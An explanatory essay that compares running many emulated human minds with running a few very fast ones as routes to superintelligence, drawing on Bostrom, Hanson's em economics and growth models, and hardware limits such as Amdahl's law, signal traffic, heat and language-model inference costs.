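# One Mind or Many: Does Concentrating Compute Lead to Superintelligence Faster?

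## What is being compared

If a human-level mind can run on a computer, its owner can copy it and choose how fast it runs. With a fixed amount of hardware, the owner could run a thousand such minds at ordinary human speed, or one at roughly a thousand times that speed. Economists, philosophers and AI theorists have disagreed since at least 2008 about which use would lead sooner to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The economist Robin Hanson expects an economy of many emulated workers, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks one faster mind above a larger number of ordinary ones. The answer affects how suddenly superintelligence might arrive and who would have it.

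### Emulations

Much of the debate concerns emulations, or ems, which are working software copies of particular human brains. To make one, engineers would have to scan a brain finely enough to record how its cells connect, work out how each cell responds to its inputs, and run the result on a computer with a real or simulated body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation, which matches the brain's outputs but not necessarily the internal causes that produce them. An emulation reproduces those causes too, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of that person would either find the memory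 or report having none.

Ems are useful for an argument about compute (the hardware and running time available to a project) because their starting ability is known. A faithful copy of a good engineer can do what the engineer can do. Any difference between a thousand copies and one very fast copy must then come from how they use the hardware.

Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or come close. In September 2026 researchers published a wiring map of the male fruit fly's whole central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* (2026). Hobbyists soon had software built on the map playing video games, but the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits the exact strength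 and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain, but they use simplified cells and inferred wiring, and the most complete of them ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who worked on the 2025 report, writes that he expects a human brain to be running on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

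### Three forms of superintelligence

The definition of superintelligence above comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which also divides it into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and thinks in a better way, so it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Katja Grace's summary for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 5* (2014), reports that Bostrom likens the gap between this last form and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. Making a chimpanzee think a thousand times faster, for example, would presumably not enable it to do algebra.

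A thousand ems at human speed amount to a mid-sized company, and many companies of that size already exist. One em with a speedup of 1,000 (a kilo-em) does a year's thinking in under nine hours, which arguably makes it a speed superintelligence as soon as it starts running. If speed alone were enough, the fast mind would win by definition. The harder question is which use of the hardware leads sooner to minds that think better than any human does.

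Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something else, and the three forms differ in what they can do directly. A large group is good at work that splits into pieces, but Bostrom thinks there may be problems that a loosely integrated group cannot solve "other than by first amplifying its own intelligence". He expects these to be problems with many interdependent parts, where nobody can check one step without the others, and perhaps problems that need concepts too deep for present humans to find or use. Some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy might be examples, and he speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly for a similar reason.

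But each form could eventually design the others. A big enough community of ordinary researchers could work out how to build a faster or better mind, which could then take on the problem the community couldn't solve. So in Bostrom's terms, all three have the same indirect reach.

Equal indirect reach means that a group and a single fast mind can eventually reach the same capabilities, but one might take a year and the other a century. The claim also depends on whether the work of designing better minds can be divided. A group should do it well if it splits into many experiments that different people can run and check separately. If it doesn't, the group will be slowest at the task it must complete to get past its own limits.

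### Counting compute

A simple piece of bookkeeping makes the options comparable:

C = N × s × c

Here C is the total compute, N is the number of minds, s is their speedup over a human, and c is the compute needed to run one mind at human speed. The formula assumes that the compute a mind needs is proportional to its speed. Anders Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) makes the same assumption about brain emulations in a note. It adds that an emulation can only run as fast as the hardware can process the brain's parts in parallel.

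Suppose a project has 1,000 units of compute, and one unit runs one em at human speed.

| Use of 1,000 units | N | s | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| More minds | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A faster mind | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Larger minds | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| A cheaper design, once someone has found it | 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Mixtures are possible too, such as ten ems at a speedup of 100.

Making minds larger is the least certain way to use extra compute. Digital minds could have far more components than a brain because they don't have to fit in a skull, but nobody knows how to add neurons to an em or how much cleverer they would make it. A high c can also be wasteful. A model that represents the branches of each neuron separately takes about 100 times as much compute to run as one that treats the neuron as a point, and if the simple model turns out to be good enough, the extra compute doesn't improve the em's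 thinking.

In the last row, unlike the others, the project has to use compute before it gains any. Suppose 200 of its ems spend a year looking for a way to run ems on less compute, and they halve c. The search uses 200 mind-years that could have gone to other work. The same hardware then yields 2,000 mind-years a year instead of 1,000, so the project makes up the 200 mind-years in about ten weeks. If the search had failed, the project would have lost them. A search can also aim for better thought at the same c, but the formula leaves this out because it has no term for quality.

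Estimates of c are rough. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a LessWrong memo whose author worked out the estimates with an AI model's help, gives about 20,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip for AI work) for one em at human speed, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. At 20,000 chips each, a thousand ems would need 20 million, slightly more than the 18 million or so that the memo gives for the entire world at the end of 2025. The estimate already includes a large reduction in c. A direct calculation from a detailed brain model gives about 200,000 chips. Skipping the synapses that are idle at a given moment and calculating with less precise numbers cuts the processing so much that memory becomes the constraint, and the requirement falls roughly tenfold.

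The compute needed might fall much further. The memo cites Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second may suffice for the brain's cognitive work, about a thousandth of what the detailed simulation needs. One could try to reach that figure by training a smaller network to imitate the em, though nobody knows how much of the person the network would preserve over months or years of thinking.

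The same memo estimates that current connections between chips would limit the speedup, s, of such an em to only about five times human speed. If that is right, no arrangement of 20 million of today's chips could achieve the speedup of 1,000 shown in the table row.

There may also be no surplus computing power to divide at first. Sandberg drew 100,000 random scenarios for how emulation might arrive and checked which ingredient came last in each. In 56% of them it was computing power, and a million dollars could then run at most one em on arrival, sometimes only a thousandth of one. Where scanning or neuroscience came last, computers had become cheap by then, so most projects could run up to about a thousand ems for the same money, and a long tail of scenarios ran into the billions. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the percentages deserve little trust. It still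 seems right that the choice between many minds and fast ones only becomes pressing if the hardware is ready before the brain scans or the neuroscience.

The formula also applies to AI systems, but with a very different value of c. By the memo's figures, the 20,000 chips that run one em could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

The formula does not measure how much work gets done. A thousand ems at human speed and one kilo-em both supply 1,000 mind-years of thought per year, but they may not accomplish the same amount. Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Her example is close to pure serial work, in which each step must follow the last, so extra workers do not shorten it. With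 parallel work, such as reading ten thousand separate documents, the ten people would do about as well as the fast one.

### Whose time counts

"Faster" here means in less calendar time. A kilo-em that needs 500 years of its own time to make a discovery finishes in six calendar months, so it is faster than a group that needs a year, even though each member of the group works for only one year.

The distinction matters most when a project has to wait for something physical. In the LessWrong memo, one step towards emulation is to grow neurons in the laboratory and observe how they change, and the cells take one to three months to mature whatever the budget. A kilo-em would experience three months as 250 years, so its owner would do better to pause it and use the machines for another task. A thousand ems at human speed would experience only three months and could work on something else in the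 meantime. Speed therefore shortens only the thinking and computing, and the more of a project is spent waiting, the less the choice between N and s can change when it finishes.

### Three different contests

"Concentrating compute" can mean putting it into one mind or putting it into one organisation. People who argue about either often end up discussing whether the minds involved want the same things, which is a separate question.

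The formula describes the comparison of one mind with many. A single owner decides how to divide a fixed total between N, s and c, and nothing else changes.

Whether a group has consistent goals is a separate matter. A thousand ems need the same compute whether they are copies of one person or of a thousand strangers. Bostrom argues that human organisations are full of inefficiencies because it is nearly impossible to give a large group complete uniformity of purpose, and that a "copy clan", a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid them. The common goal is part of his definition, and copying alone may not supply it, since two copies of an ambitious person can both want the same promotion. In this debate, a clan usually means the set of ems copied from one original human, whether or not they agree. The researcher Carl Shulman calls a clan a superorganism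 if its members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group contains many minds but may act like one agent, so evidence that quarrelsome teams waste effort does not count against it.

Another comparison is between one project that holds most of the world's compute and many projects that share it. This underlies the distinction between a local takeoff, a rapid rise in capability inside one project, and a distributed takeoff, which spreads across many projects and the wider economy. At the extreme, a local takeoff might produce a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent rivals. Neither kind of takeoff determines how many minds there are. A dominant project could run a million ordinary ems, and a singleton could be a government with a large staff. Ten rival projects with 100 units of compute each could each use all of it to run one em at a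 speedup of 100.

Arguments for one kind of concentration do not carry over to the other. Suppose a single fast mind is shown to beat a committee on the same hardware. That gives a project with 50 of the world's 1,000 units a good reason to run one em at a speedup of 50, but not yet a reason to expect to outpace the owners of the other 950 units, who can act on the same argument.

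## Hanson's economy of many emulated workers

Hanson's forecast assumes that computing hardware has many owners, each looking for the most profitable thing to run on it. He first described this world in a magazine essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), then built a mathematical model of its economic growth, and filled in the details in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018). In these works he considers what people would do with ems (emulated human minds) if ems arrived before any other AI of human ability, rather than how to reach superintelligence soonest. He predicts a huge population of em workers, with very fast minds in some of the jobs.

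### Copying one lawyer

Hanson's example from 1994 is an em who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy would start from scratch. He supposes that she doesn't mind whether there are more people like her, so she agrees as long as the copy can earn enough for a life worth living. If lawyers' wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so nobody has to give it any money.

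Suppose an em costs $20,000 a year to run and contract lawyers earn $150,000. A copy of an em lawyer then earns $130,000 more than it costs, so people make more copies. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, but copying stays profitable until the wage is close to the lowest income that a capable em will accept. Even if most ems refuse to be copied on such terms, a small minority of willing ones is enough, provided it has too many members to agree to keep wages up. In the end there are more contract lawyers than before, most of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large share of the new ones are copies of one person.

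The same thing happens more slowly in trades where no em has experience. Investors lend a few ems the money to learn the trade and then copy the best ones, so millions of workers share the cost of a single training. Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and engineers have found 1,000 useful small adjustments to em minds.

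The em economy can't start until the hardware to run an em costs less than a human worker, and it currently costs far more. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), an analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow, estimates that an eight-chip AI server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply. At a similar price per chip, the 20,000 chips that the LessWrong memo allows for one em would cost about a billion dollars.

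### Why the economy grows faster

Factories today can make machines faster than anyone can train skilled workers. Each worker therefore ends up with more machines and gains less from each extra one. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson remarked that a person with 1,000 machines is not much more productive than a person with 500. This obstacle shrinks if factories can make workers too.

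Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts the point into a standard growth model:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson uses 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. With these values, doubling computers and other capital but not labour raises output by 43%. Doubling labour as well raises it by 71%. Diminishing returns are weaker in the second case but remain, because the exponents add up to 0.77, which is less than 1.

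He then splits labour into humans (H) and machines intelligent enough to replace them (U), so that L = H + U. While computers are expensive, U is zero. Once they are cheap enough, investors put money into machine workers until these earn the same return as any other computer. From then on the yearly wage is

w = (I + p) × P

where P is the price of the hardware for one worker, I is the interest rate and p is the yearly rate at which hardware prices fall. If the hardware costs $40,000, interest is 15% and prices halve every two years (p is then about 35%), the wage is about $20,000. Two years later it is $10,000. A human who lives on wages is ruined by this, though one who owns a fixed share of the capital gets richer as the economy grows.

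The growth rate g also changes. If a is the growth rate of general technology and n that of the human population, the model gives:

Without machine workers: g = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

With machine workers: g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets a at 1% and n at 1.5%, and assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Without machine workers, the economy in his model grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. With them, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

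That is a tenfold increase. From the first formula to the second, the numerator grows about fivefold because labour has become a product whose price falls as fast as that of computers. The denominator halves because labour no longer limits the returns to capital. So with Hanson's numbers, falling computer prices account for more of the speed-up than weaker diminishing returns do. If computer prices stopped falling, the second formula would give growth of about 4.3% a year, the same as today.

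The result is sensitive to the exponents. Raising all three by a fifth, while lowering technological growth to keep the economy's growth rate before machine workers unchanged, cuts the doubling time from 18 months to less than six. If customers insist on humans for some jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months. Hanson also tries a version in which technology improves with experience of production. In that version, lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth keeps accelerating. He prefers the version with fixed rates of technical progress because it is more conservative.

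### Eighteen months or a few weeks

In his later work Hanson expects much faster growth. *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) argues that, while land and raw materials are still plentiful, ems and machines can increase together without diminishing returns, so the economy might double in a month, a week or less. In the equation, this means that the exponents on everything factories can make add up to 1. The time output takes to double is then the time the factories need to build a second set of machines, ems and factories.

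The assumption is delicate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises recent AI growth models built the same way, because diminishing returns eventually come back if the sum is even slightly below 1, and output grows rapidly towards infinity if it is above 1. This criticism doesn't apply to Hanson's older model, which starts from 0.77, but that model gives 18 months rather than a few weeks.

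Hanson bases his estimate that the economy would double every few weeks on factories and on history. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* (2016) quotes the passage on factories. Machine shops and factories today need about one to three months to make a set of machines equal to their own, and Hanson expects innovation to shorten this. He makes the historical argument in his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Hanson says that another jump of this size would bring the doubling time to between a week and a month. But two past jumps are thin evidence, and his own multipliers give a slower range, since 15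 years divided by 250 is about three weeks and divided by 60 is three months.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* now gives a more careful estimate of the factory side. It uses official American tables of what each of 398 sectors buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole production chain could reproduce itself if machines did all the work by present methods. After allowing for robots, computing, poorer mines and construction time, it estimates that production capacity would double every nine to fourteen months, depending on how hard the plants are run. If people consume part of the output instead of reinvesting it all, doubling takes roughly one to two years. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar also estimate a doubling time of about a year with current technology, and expect doubling in days or weeks only with nanotechnology.

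Much of the difference probably arises because a machine shop that copies its own lathes in two months has not copied the steelworks, the power station or its own building. For an economy to double in weeks, manufacturing would have to be much better than today's. Ems might well develop such manufacturing, but an em economy that started with present factories would more likely double in a year or so.

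### Why fast minds don't speed up growth

Hanson writes that the speed of ems "should not much increase growth", and he lists the contrary view among the myths about growth. Since he takes the cost of an em to be proportional to its speed, a kilo-em, which thinks a thousand times faster than an ordinary em, supplies no more mind-years than 1,000 ordinary ems on the same hardware, and L in the equation does not change. Growth is limited by how fast factories can make more factories and more ems, and faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes such as the cooling of steel.

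The model treats labour as a quantity that can be added up, which seems reasonable for an economy that grows mainly by building more of what it already has. Hanson thinks innovation would matter less to such an economy than it does to ours. But the growth equations can't represent the advantage that one fast em has in serial work. Because the model assumes that one mind and many are equivalent, it can't settle which would reach superintelligence sooner.

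### Clans, teams and spurs

When copying workers is cheap, employers want only copies of the best person for each job. Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages, each descended from one exceptionally able and hard-working person. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* gives the figure as a few hundred. Trillions of ems might so have fewer distinct personalities than a village, and an em who met a stranger from a well-known clan would already know a good deal about him.

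Copying an individual upsets friendships, because ten copies of one friend and three of another can't all keep the old relationship. Hanson's solution is for employers to copy whole teams, whose members start together, mostly socialise with each other, and end or retire together. Teams would still be mixed, usually with at most one member from any clan. Employers would look for members who resemble each other socially but have different information and ways of thinking.

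Spurs, the copies that exist for one short task, do most of the work. In the 2012 talk, a plumber makes 1,000 copies of himself in the morning. Each does a two-hour job, and all but one then end. The survivor remembers a leisurely two-hour working day, and his customers have had 2,000 hours of plumbing. Hanson estimates that spurs cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, since the employer doesn't pay for rest and leisure. But whatever the other 999 learned is lost unless they passed it on. That matters little for a blocked drain, but it could matter a good deal for a scientific project in which people develop a feel for the problem over years.

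The first ems would run at about human speed. According to *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, most would soon move to a common speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. The main reason is that skills go out of date as the economy changes. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson argues that ems would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into one economic doubling. At a speedup of 1,000, a one-month doubling lasts 83 subjective years. If the economy doubled once a year instead, a speedup of about 100 would be enough, so the prediction that a typical em would run at about 1,000 times human speed depends on the disputed growth estimate.

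Distance favours slower ems, because signals take time to travel and a faster mind notices shorter delays. Kilo-ems have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to converse naturally in virtual reality. Hanson expects typical speeds to decline slowly as em cities spread out.

### Which jobs go to fast minds

Hanson thinks speed would be worth paying for in particular jobs, even though it does little for growth as a whole. Some of his reasons concern matching an em's speed to its work and contacts. An em who controls a small, quick machine needs quick reactions, while one who steers a supertanker can be slow. Ems who talk to each other a lot want similar speeds, so speeds would cluster at a few standard values. Ems who deal with humans would stay near human speed. Communication delays would limit the speed of anyone who has to talk to people far away.

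Owners would also use fast ems on any project that might otherwise take a large part of the time in which the economy doubles, or that a competitor is working on too. Hanson imagines a software race in which both sides run at the highest possible speed and spend a great deal of money in what looks from outside like an instant. A faster mind can out-think its opponent in a negotiation, which benefits its employer but not necessarily the economy. An em might also sleep and take holidays at high speed and return to work two minutes later.

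Coordination is the reason that bears most on concentration. If two tasks affect each other, an owner can give them to two ems who talk from time to time, or to one em running twice as fast who does both. The single em doesn't have to explain anything to a colleague, but it is probably worse at one of the tasks than a specialist would be, and it loses time whenever it switches. Hanson thinks slow ems do fewer tasks better while fast ems coordinate more of them, so a fast em is the better choice when tasks closely affect each other. He gives management and the design of large software systems as the main cases.

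Hanson's example of management is a firm of 341 ems, with 256 ordinary workers and one boss for every four people at each level, which makes 64, 16, four and finally one boss. He replaces the top 21 bosses with a single em running 21 times as fast. The hardware bill is about the same, since 21 units of 341, or 6%, still go on senior management. But the 21 bosses no longer need to meet with each other, and when the new boss needs to talk to a subordinate, the subordinate speeds up for the conversation. A LessWrong post about the talk, *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, objects that if workers can be created and ended within minutes, a firm may not need a hierarchy at all. This seems right for the plumber, whose jobs are unrelated to each other. It is less convincing for a firm designing an aircraft, where somebody has to check that parts such as the wing and fuselage still fit together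 as the design changes.

Hanson describes two ways ems could write software. In one, a developer designs the main modules of a system and then splits into copies, one for each module, which split again to write the parts. As the copies finish their parts, most of them end, until one is left to test the whole system. Every copy remembers the original design, but the last one doesn't remember writing the other copies' modules. In the other, a single very fast em, or a small team, spends a subjective lifetime writing the entire system. At a speedup of 1,000, fifty subjective years of work would take 18 days.

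Running very fast has drawbacks besides the hardware it requires. Computers seem slower to a faster mind, so they are less useful to it. Hanson also expects minds to grow inflexible with experience and to lose out to younger ems after a few subjective centuries. A kilo-em experiences 300 years in under four months. Its owner could restart it from an earlier backup, but the backup would lack everything it had learned since.

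The model therefore already includes a good deal of concentration. One em might fill the top thousand management posts of a large organisation, and he might also own much of it, because a fast boss would tend to be rich. But he would still have thousands of workers under him, and other firms would have bosses just as fast.

### If the assumptions fail

In the 2012 talk, Hanson uses competitive markets with little regulation as a reference point because economists' predictions are most reliable there. He doesn't rule out concentrations of power. If governments limited copying, wages would stay above the cost of hardware and the em population would be smaller. He doubts such limits would last without worldwide enforcement and heavy surveillance, because people would be strongly tempted to make illegal copies that cost $20,000 and earn $150,000. He also sees a risk in delay, since hardware would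 keep getting cheaper and the eventual change would be more sudden. A law that limited the number of copies but not their speed would give owners a reason to run the permitted ems as fast as they could.

Sellers could also limit competition. Hanson noted in 1994 that a clan might decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep its price up, much as a software company charges far more than it costs to copy a program. There would then be fewer ems, earning higher wages. If scanning stayed expensive, or if hardware was so cheap at the start that the earliest ems could run very fast, he thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job. The argument about wages applies only to owners who want to sell labour. A project that uses its ems to design better minds need not make copies until the wage falls, and can divide its hardware however suits the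 research.

*The Age of Em* also supposes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive. Alexander complained in 2016 that Hanson based this on informal conversations with AI researchers and set aside surveys of hundreds of them that gave much earlier dates. Alexander was right to object, since AI models helped with every part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* and nobody has emulated a brain. Hanson has nevertheless grown more confident. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* he raises the chance that the book will be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%, and argues that the scenario would hold even if ems earned only a tenth of the world's income. Part of his case doesn't depend on ems. The argument in the 2008 article requires only machines that can do most important mental work as well as people, and any such software can be copied. His predictions about clans,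 friendships within teams and inflexible old minds do depend on ems.

Hanson's most important assumption for superintelligence is that nobody can usefully redesign an em. He assumes engineers can copy a brain, speed it up and adjust it in small ways, but can't extract its musical ability, for example, or merge two copies that have diverged. He expects the range of possible adjustments to widen slowly and perhaps add little value. If ems could be usefully redesigned, owners could pay for research into cheaper or better minds, as well as choosing between more minds and faster ones. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that the era of ems would end once people could substantially modify brains or build other AI at a competitive cost.

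That seems unlikely to take long. Alexander points out that ems would remove the main obstacles to brain research. An experimenter could change one region of an em's brain without surgery, run the same trial on thousands of identical copies, and restore any that went wrong from a backup. Hanson expects the em era to last only one or two calendar years, but a kilo-em would experience one or two thousand years in that time. The assumption would hold throughout only if scientists with ideal experimental subjects worked on the brain for all that time without learning how to improve it much.

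## What it costs to run one mind faster

Under the formula C = N × s × c, one kilo-em uses as much hardware as 1,000 ordinary ems. Hanson thinks this is roughly right over a wide middle range of speeds. An em that runs extremely fast or extremely slowly costs more per thought. If the middle range extends well past a speedup of 1,000, an owner can replace 1,000 ordinary ems with one kilo-em without losing any total thinking time.

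### Why speed might be cheap

Neurons are slow, but a brain has tens of billions of them working at once. An electronic processor is fast enough to simulate many neurons by updating them one after another. Suppose 1,000 ems each run on their own rack of computers. To run one of them 1,000 times faster instead, the owner spreads its neurons over all 1,000 racks. Each rack then has a thousandth as many neurons to update but updates each one 1,000 times as often, so it does as many calculations per second as before. The owner pays extra only for the communication between racks.

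The "top cheap" speed is Hanson's term for the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, estimates it in two ways. The first compares signal speeds. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, one million to 300 million times faster. The second starts from a real neuron's reaction time, which is usually at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest known circuits can switch about ten billion times in that period. If a program could use 10,000 of these switching steps to work out whether a neuron fires, the em would run about a million times faster than a human.

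Hanson therefore guesses that cost stays proportional to speed up to about a million times human speed. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed costs more than 1%, and the cost rises without limit as the em approaches some maximum, perhaps a billion times human speed.

A millionfold speedup assumes very good hardware. The signal calculation assumes a machine the size of a brain. If the em's hardware fills a hall 150 metres across, its signals travel about 1,000 times as far, and the lower estimate falls from a million to about a thousand. The neuron calculation assumes the fastest circuits ever built, and *Scales* concedes that the cost of energy and cooling might rule them out.

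### Very slow minds

An em has to keep its memories however slowly it thinks. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson used this to estimate how slow the slowest ems would be. If storing an em's mind costs m a year, and the processing for human speed costs h a year, then

cost per year = m + h × s

cost per year of the em's own time = m/s + h

While m/s is small, halving an em's speed halves the bill. Once the em is so slow that storage costs as much as processing, slowing it further saves little, and each thought gets more expensive. Hanson estimates that the two costs are equal at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

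On these figures, storage is a negligible part of the cost at human speed, so saving on it is no reason to prefer one kilo-em to 1,000 ordinary ems. But the estimate uses the price of cheap, slow storage, and a running em needs most of its data close to the processors. In the LessWrong memo's estimate of 20,000 chips for one em, memory was already the constraint at human speed. If the constraint is memory capacity rather than bandwidth, a somewhat faster em could run on the same chips and would cost less per thought.

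### An argument for a few very fast ems

*The Duplicator* (2021), by Holden Karnofsky, argues that productivity could explode if people could be copied. A LessWrong commenter replied that a world with huge numbers of ems (emulated human minds) might never arrive. The commenter argued that a brain should be easy to split between processors, and that one person thinking 1,000 times faster would beat 1,000 people who each have to learn the problem and then talk to each other. Each data centre would therefore hold only one em or a handful. The commenter expected these ems to soon learn to enlarge their own minds, so that more hardware would go into bigger minds instead of more of them.

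A critic answered that higher clock speeds (the number of steps a processor takes per second) need disproportionately more power. This is true of chips. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed times the square of its voltage, and higher clock speeds usually need higher voltage. If the voltage had to rise in proportion, doubling the clock speed would take eight times the power, or four times the energy per calculation. But the proposal was to add more processors of the same kind, and its author pointed out that the argument would still work if only one clock speed existed.

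The critic also cited Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from using many processors on a task when only part of it can be divided:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

S is how many times faster the task finishes, n is the number of processors, and p is the share of the work that they can do in parallel. If 99.9% of the work of running an em is parallel and the owner uses 1,000 processors, S = 1 / (0.001 + 0.000999), or about 500, so about half of the processors' time is wasted. S can never exceed 1,000, however many processors the owner adds, because the 0.1% of the work that can't be done in parallel still takes just as long.

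Solving the formula for n gives the cost of each speed. With p = 0.999:

| Speed gained | Processors needed | Cost per thought, compared with one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 111 | 1.1 times |
| 500 | 999 | 2 times |
| 900 | 8,991 | 10 times |
| 990 | 98,901 | 100 times |

These costs follow the same pattern as Hanson's curve, nearly flat at first and then rising without limit, but they stay low only up to a speedup of a few hundred times. That speedup depends almost entirely on the serial share, the fraction of the work that must be done in sequence, which nobody knows for a brain. The advocate of fast ems guessed that a million machines might run one em 500,000 times faster, which would require a serial share of one part in a million.

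Amdahl's law limits how fast an em can run, because emulating a brain involves serial steps. As the critic acknowledged, the law is also a reason to want a fast em, because adding more ems wouldn't speed up the serial steps in their work.

### Traffic between neurons

The critic thought communication would be the serial part, because each processor would have to wait for signals from neurons that other processors are simulating. Similarly, giving each parameter of a language model its own processor wouldn't make the model run billions of times faster. With about one processor per neuron, most processors would be idle most of the time, and the best use of more hardware would be to run another brain.

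Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. In the example, running a brain at human speed takes 10 units of processing and 1 unit of data traffic per second, and a machine can handle 10 units of each. Two machines have enough processing power for double speed, but if both need the whole brain's data in half the time, the traffic rises to 4 units. Traffic grows as the square of the speedup, reaching 9 units at triple speed and 16 at quadruple speed. The commenter concluded that adding machines stops helping after a speedup of about three, when traffic is just under 10 units.

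That conclusion holds only if all the traffic goes through one connection with a capacity of 10 units. If every machine has its own connection of 10 units, the limit is a speedup of ten, because at a speedup of s each machine has to receive only s units. Either limit is far below 1,000, so the assumption that every machine needs all the data matters more than the exact arithmetic.

The advocate of fast ems rejected that assumption. Signals in a brain travel at tens of metres per second and have to cross the space between their source and destination. If each machine simulated one small cube of the brain, it would therefore need to exchange signals only with the machines simulating the six neighbouring cubes. The other commenter agreed that this would help a lot, but noted that smaller cubes have more surface area relative to their volume, so traffic would still grow faster than processing.

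At a speedup of s, the owner divides the brain into s cubes, and the surface of each shrinks by a factor of s^(2/3). Signals cross that surface s times as often, so the traffic per machine grows as s^(1/3). Each of a kilo-em's machines (s = 1,000) would therefore handle about 10 times as much traffic as at a speedup of one, instead of 1,000 times as much if every machine needed all the data. That seems affordable. However, dividing the brain into cubes doesn't reduce the time each message takes to arrive.

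The commenters also disagreed about whether these limits would matter early on. One suggested that the first ems would have too little hardware to reach them, and that by the time hardware was plentiful, ems would have found ways to use it for bigger brains. The critic replied that some chips built to imitate neurons already simulate about 100 million neurons in one system, so designers have been moving towards very large numbers of small processors for some time. The advocate was then no longer sure that a few fast ems would come first. The order depends on which hardware is ready when the first em is, and no one in the thread offered a way to settle that.

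### Distance and heat

Signal delays also matter between ems. Hanson's limit for kilo-ems is about 15 kilometres apart, because light takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel that distance and back, which feels to a kilo-em like a tenth of a second. For ems running at a million times human speed, the limit would be 15 metres, so a team of them would have to share a building.

Heat makes it harder to keep the hardware close together. Within the range where cost is proportional to speed, a thought takes the same energy whether a fast em or a slow one has it. But a kilo-em has to use in one place the power that 1,000 ordinary ems could spread over 1,000 cities. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so an em that needs 20,000 of them at human speed would use about 14 megawatts. A kilo-em on the same technology would use 14 gigawatts, about the output of fourteen large nuclear reactors, in a space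 small enough for its signals to cross in time. Ems won't be practical until hardware is much more efficient, and each gain in efficiency would shrink the problem. A fast em would still need more elaborate cooling than the same processors spread over many sites.

Short bursts of speed may be cheaper. Hanson notes that an em whose hardware can absorb a lot of heat before overheating could briefly run faster without a bigger cooling system. For longer periods it could move to faster hardware, though the move itself might be expensive.

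### Speed and output in language models

AI companies already face a version of this choice. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips have to read the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, from memory. One reading can serve many users at once. A company can therefore aim for low latency (a short wait for each token) or high throughput (many tokens per chip across all users).

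Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, models this choice for the research group Epoch AI. The simplest case is one chip and short conversations:

time per token = the larger of (size of parameters ÷ memory speed) and (2 × number of parameters × users ÷ calculation speed)

With the peak figures for an H100, the two terms are equal at about 300 users. Up to that number, adding a user slows nobody down. A company that gave the whole chip to one user would waste more than 99% of its computing capacity without getting that user's tokens out any sooner.

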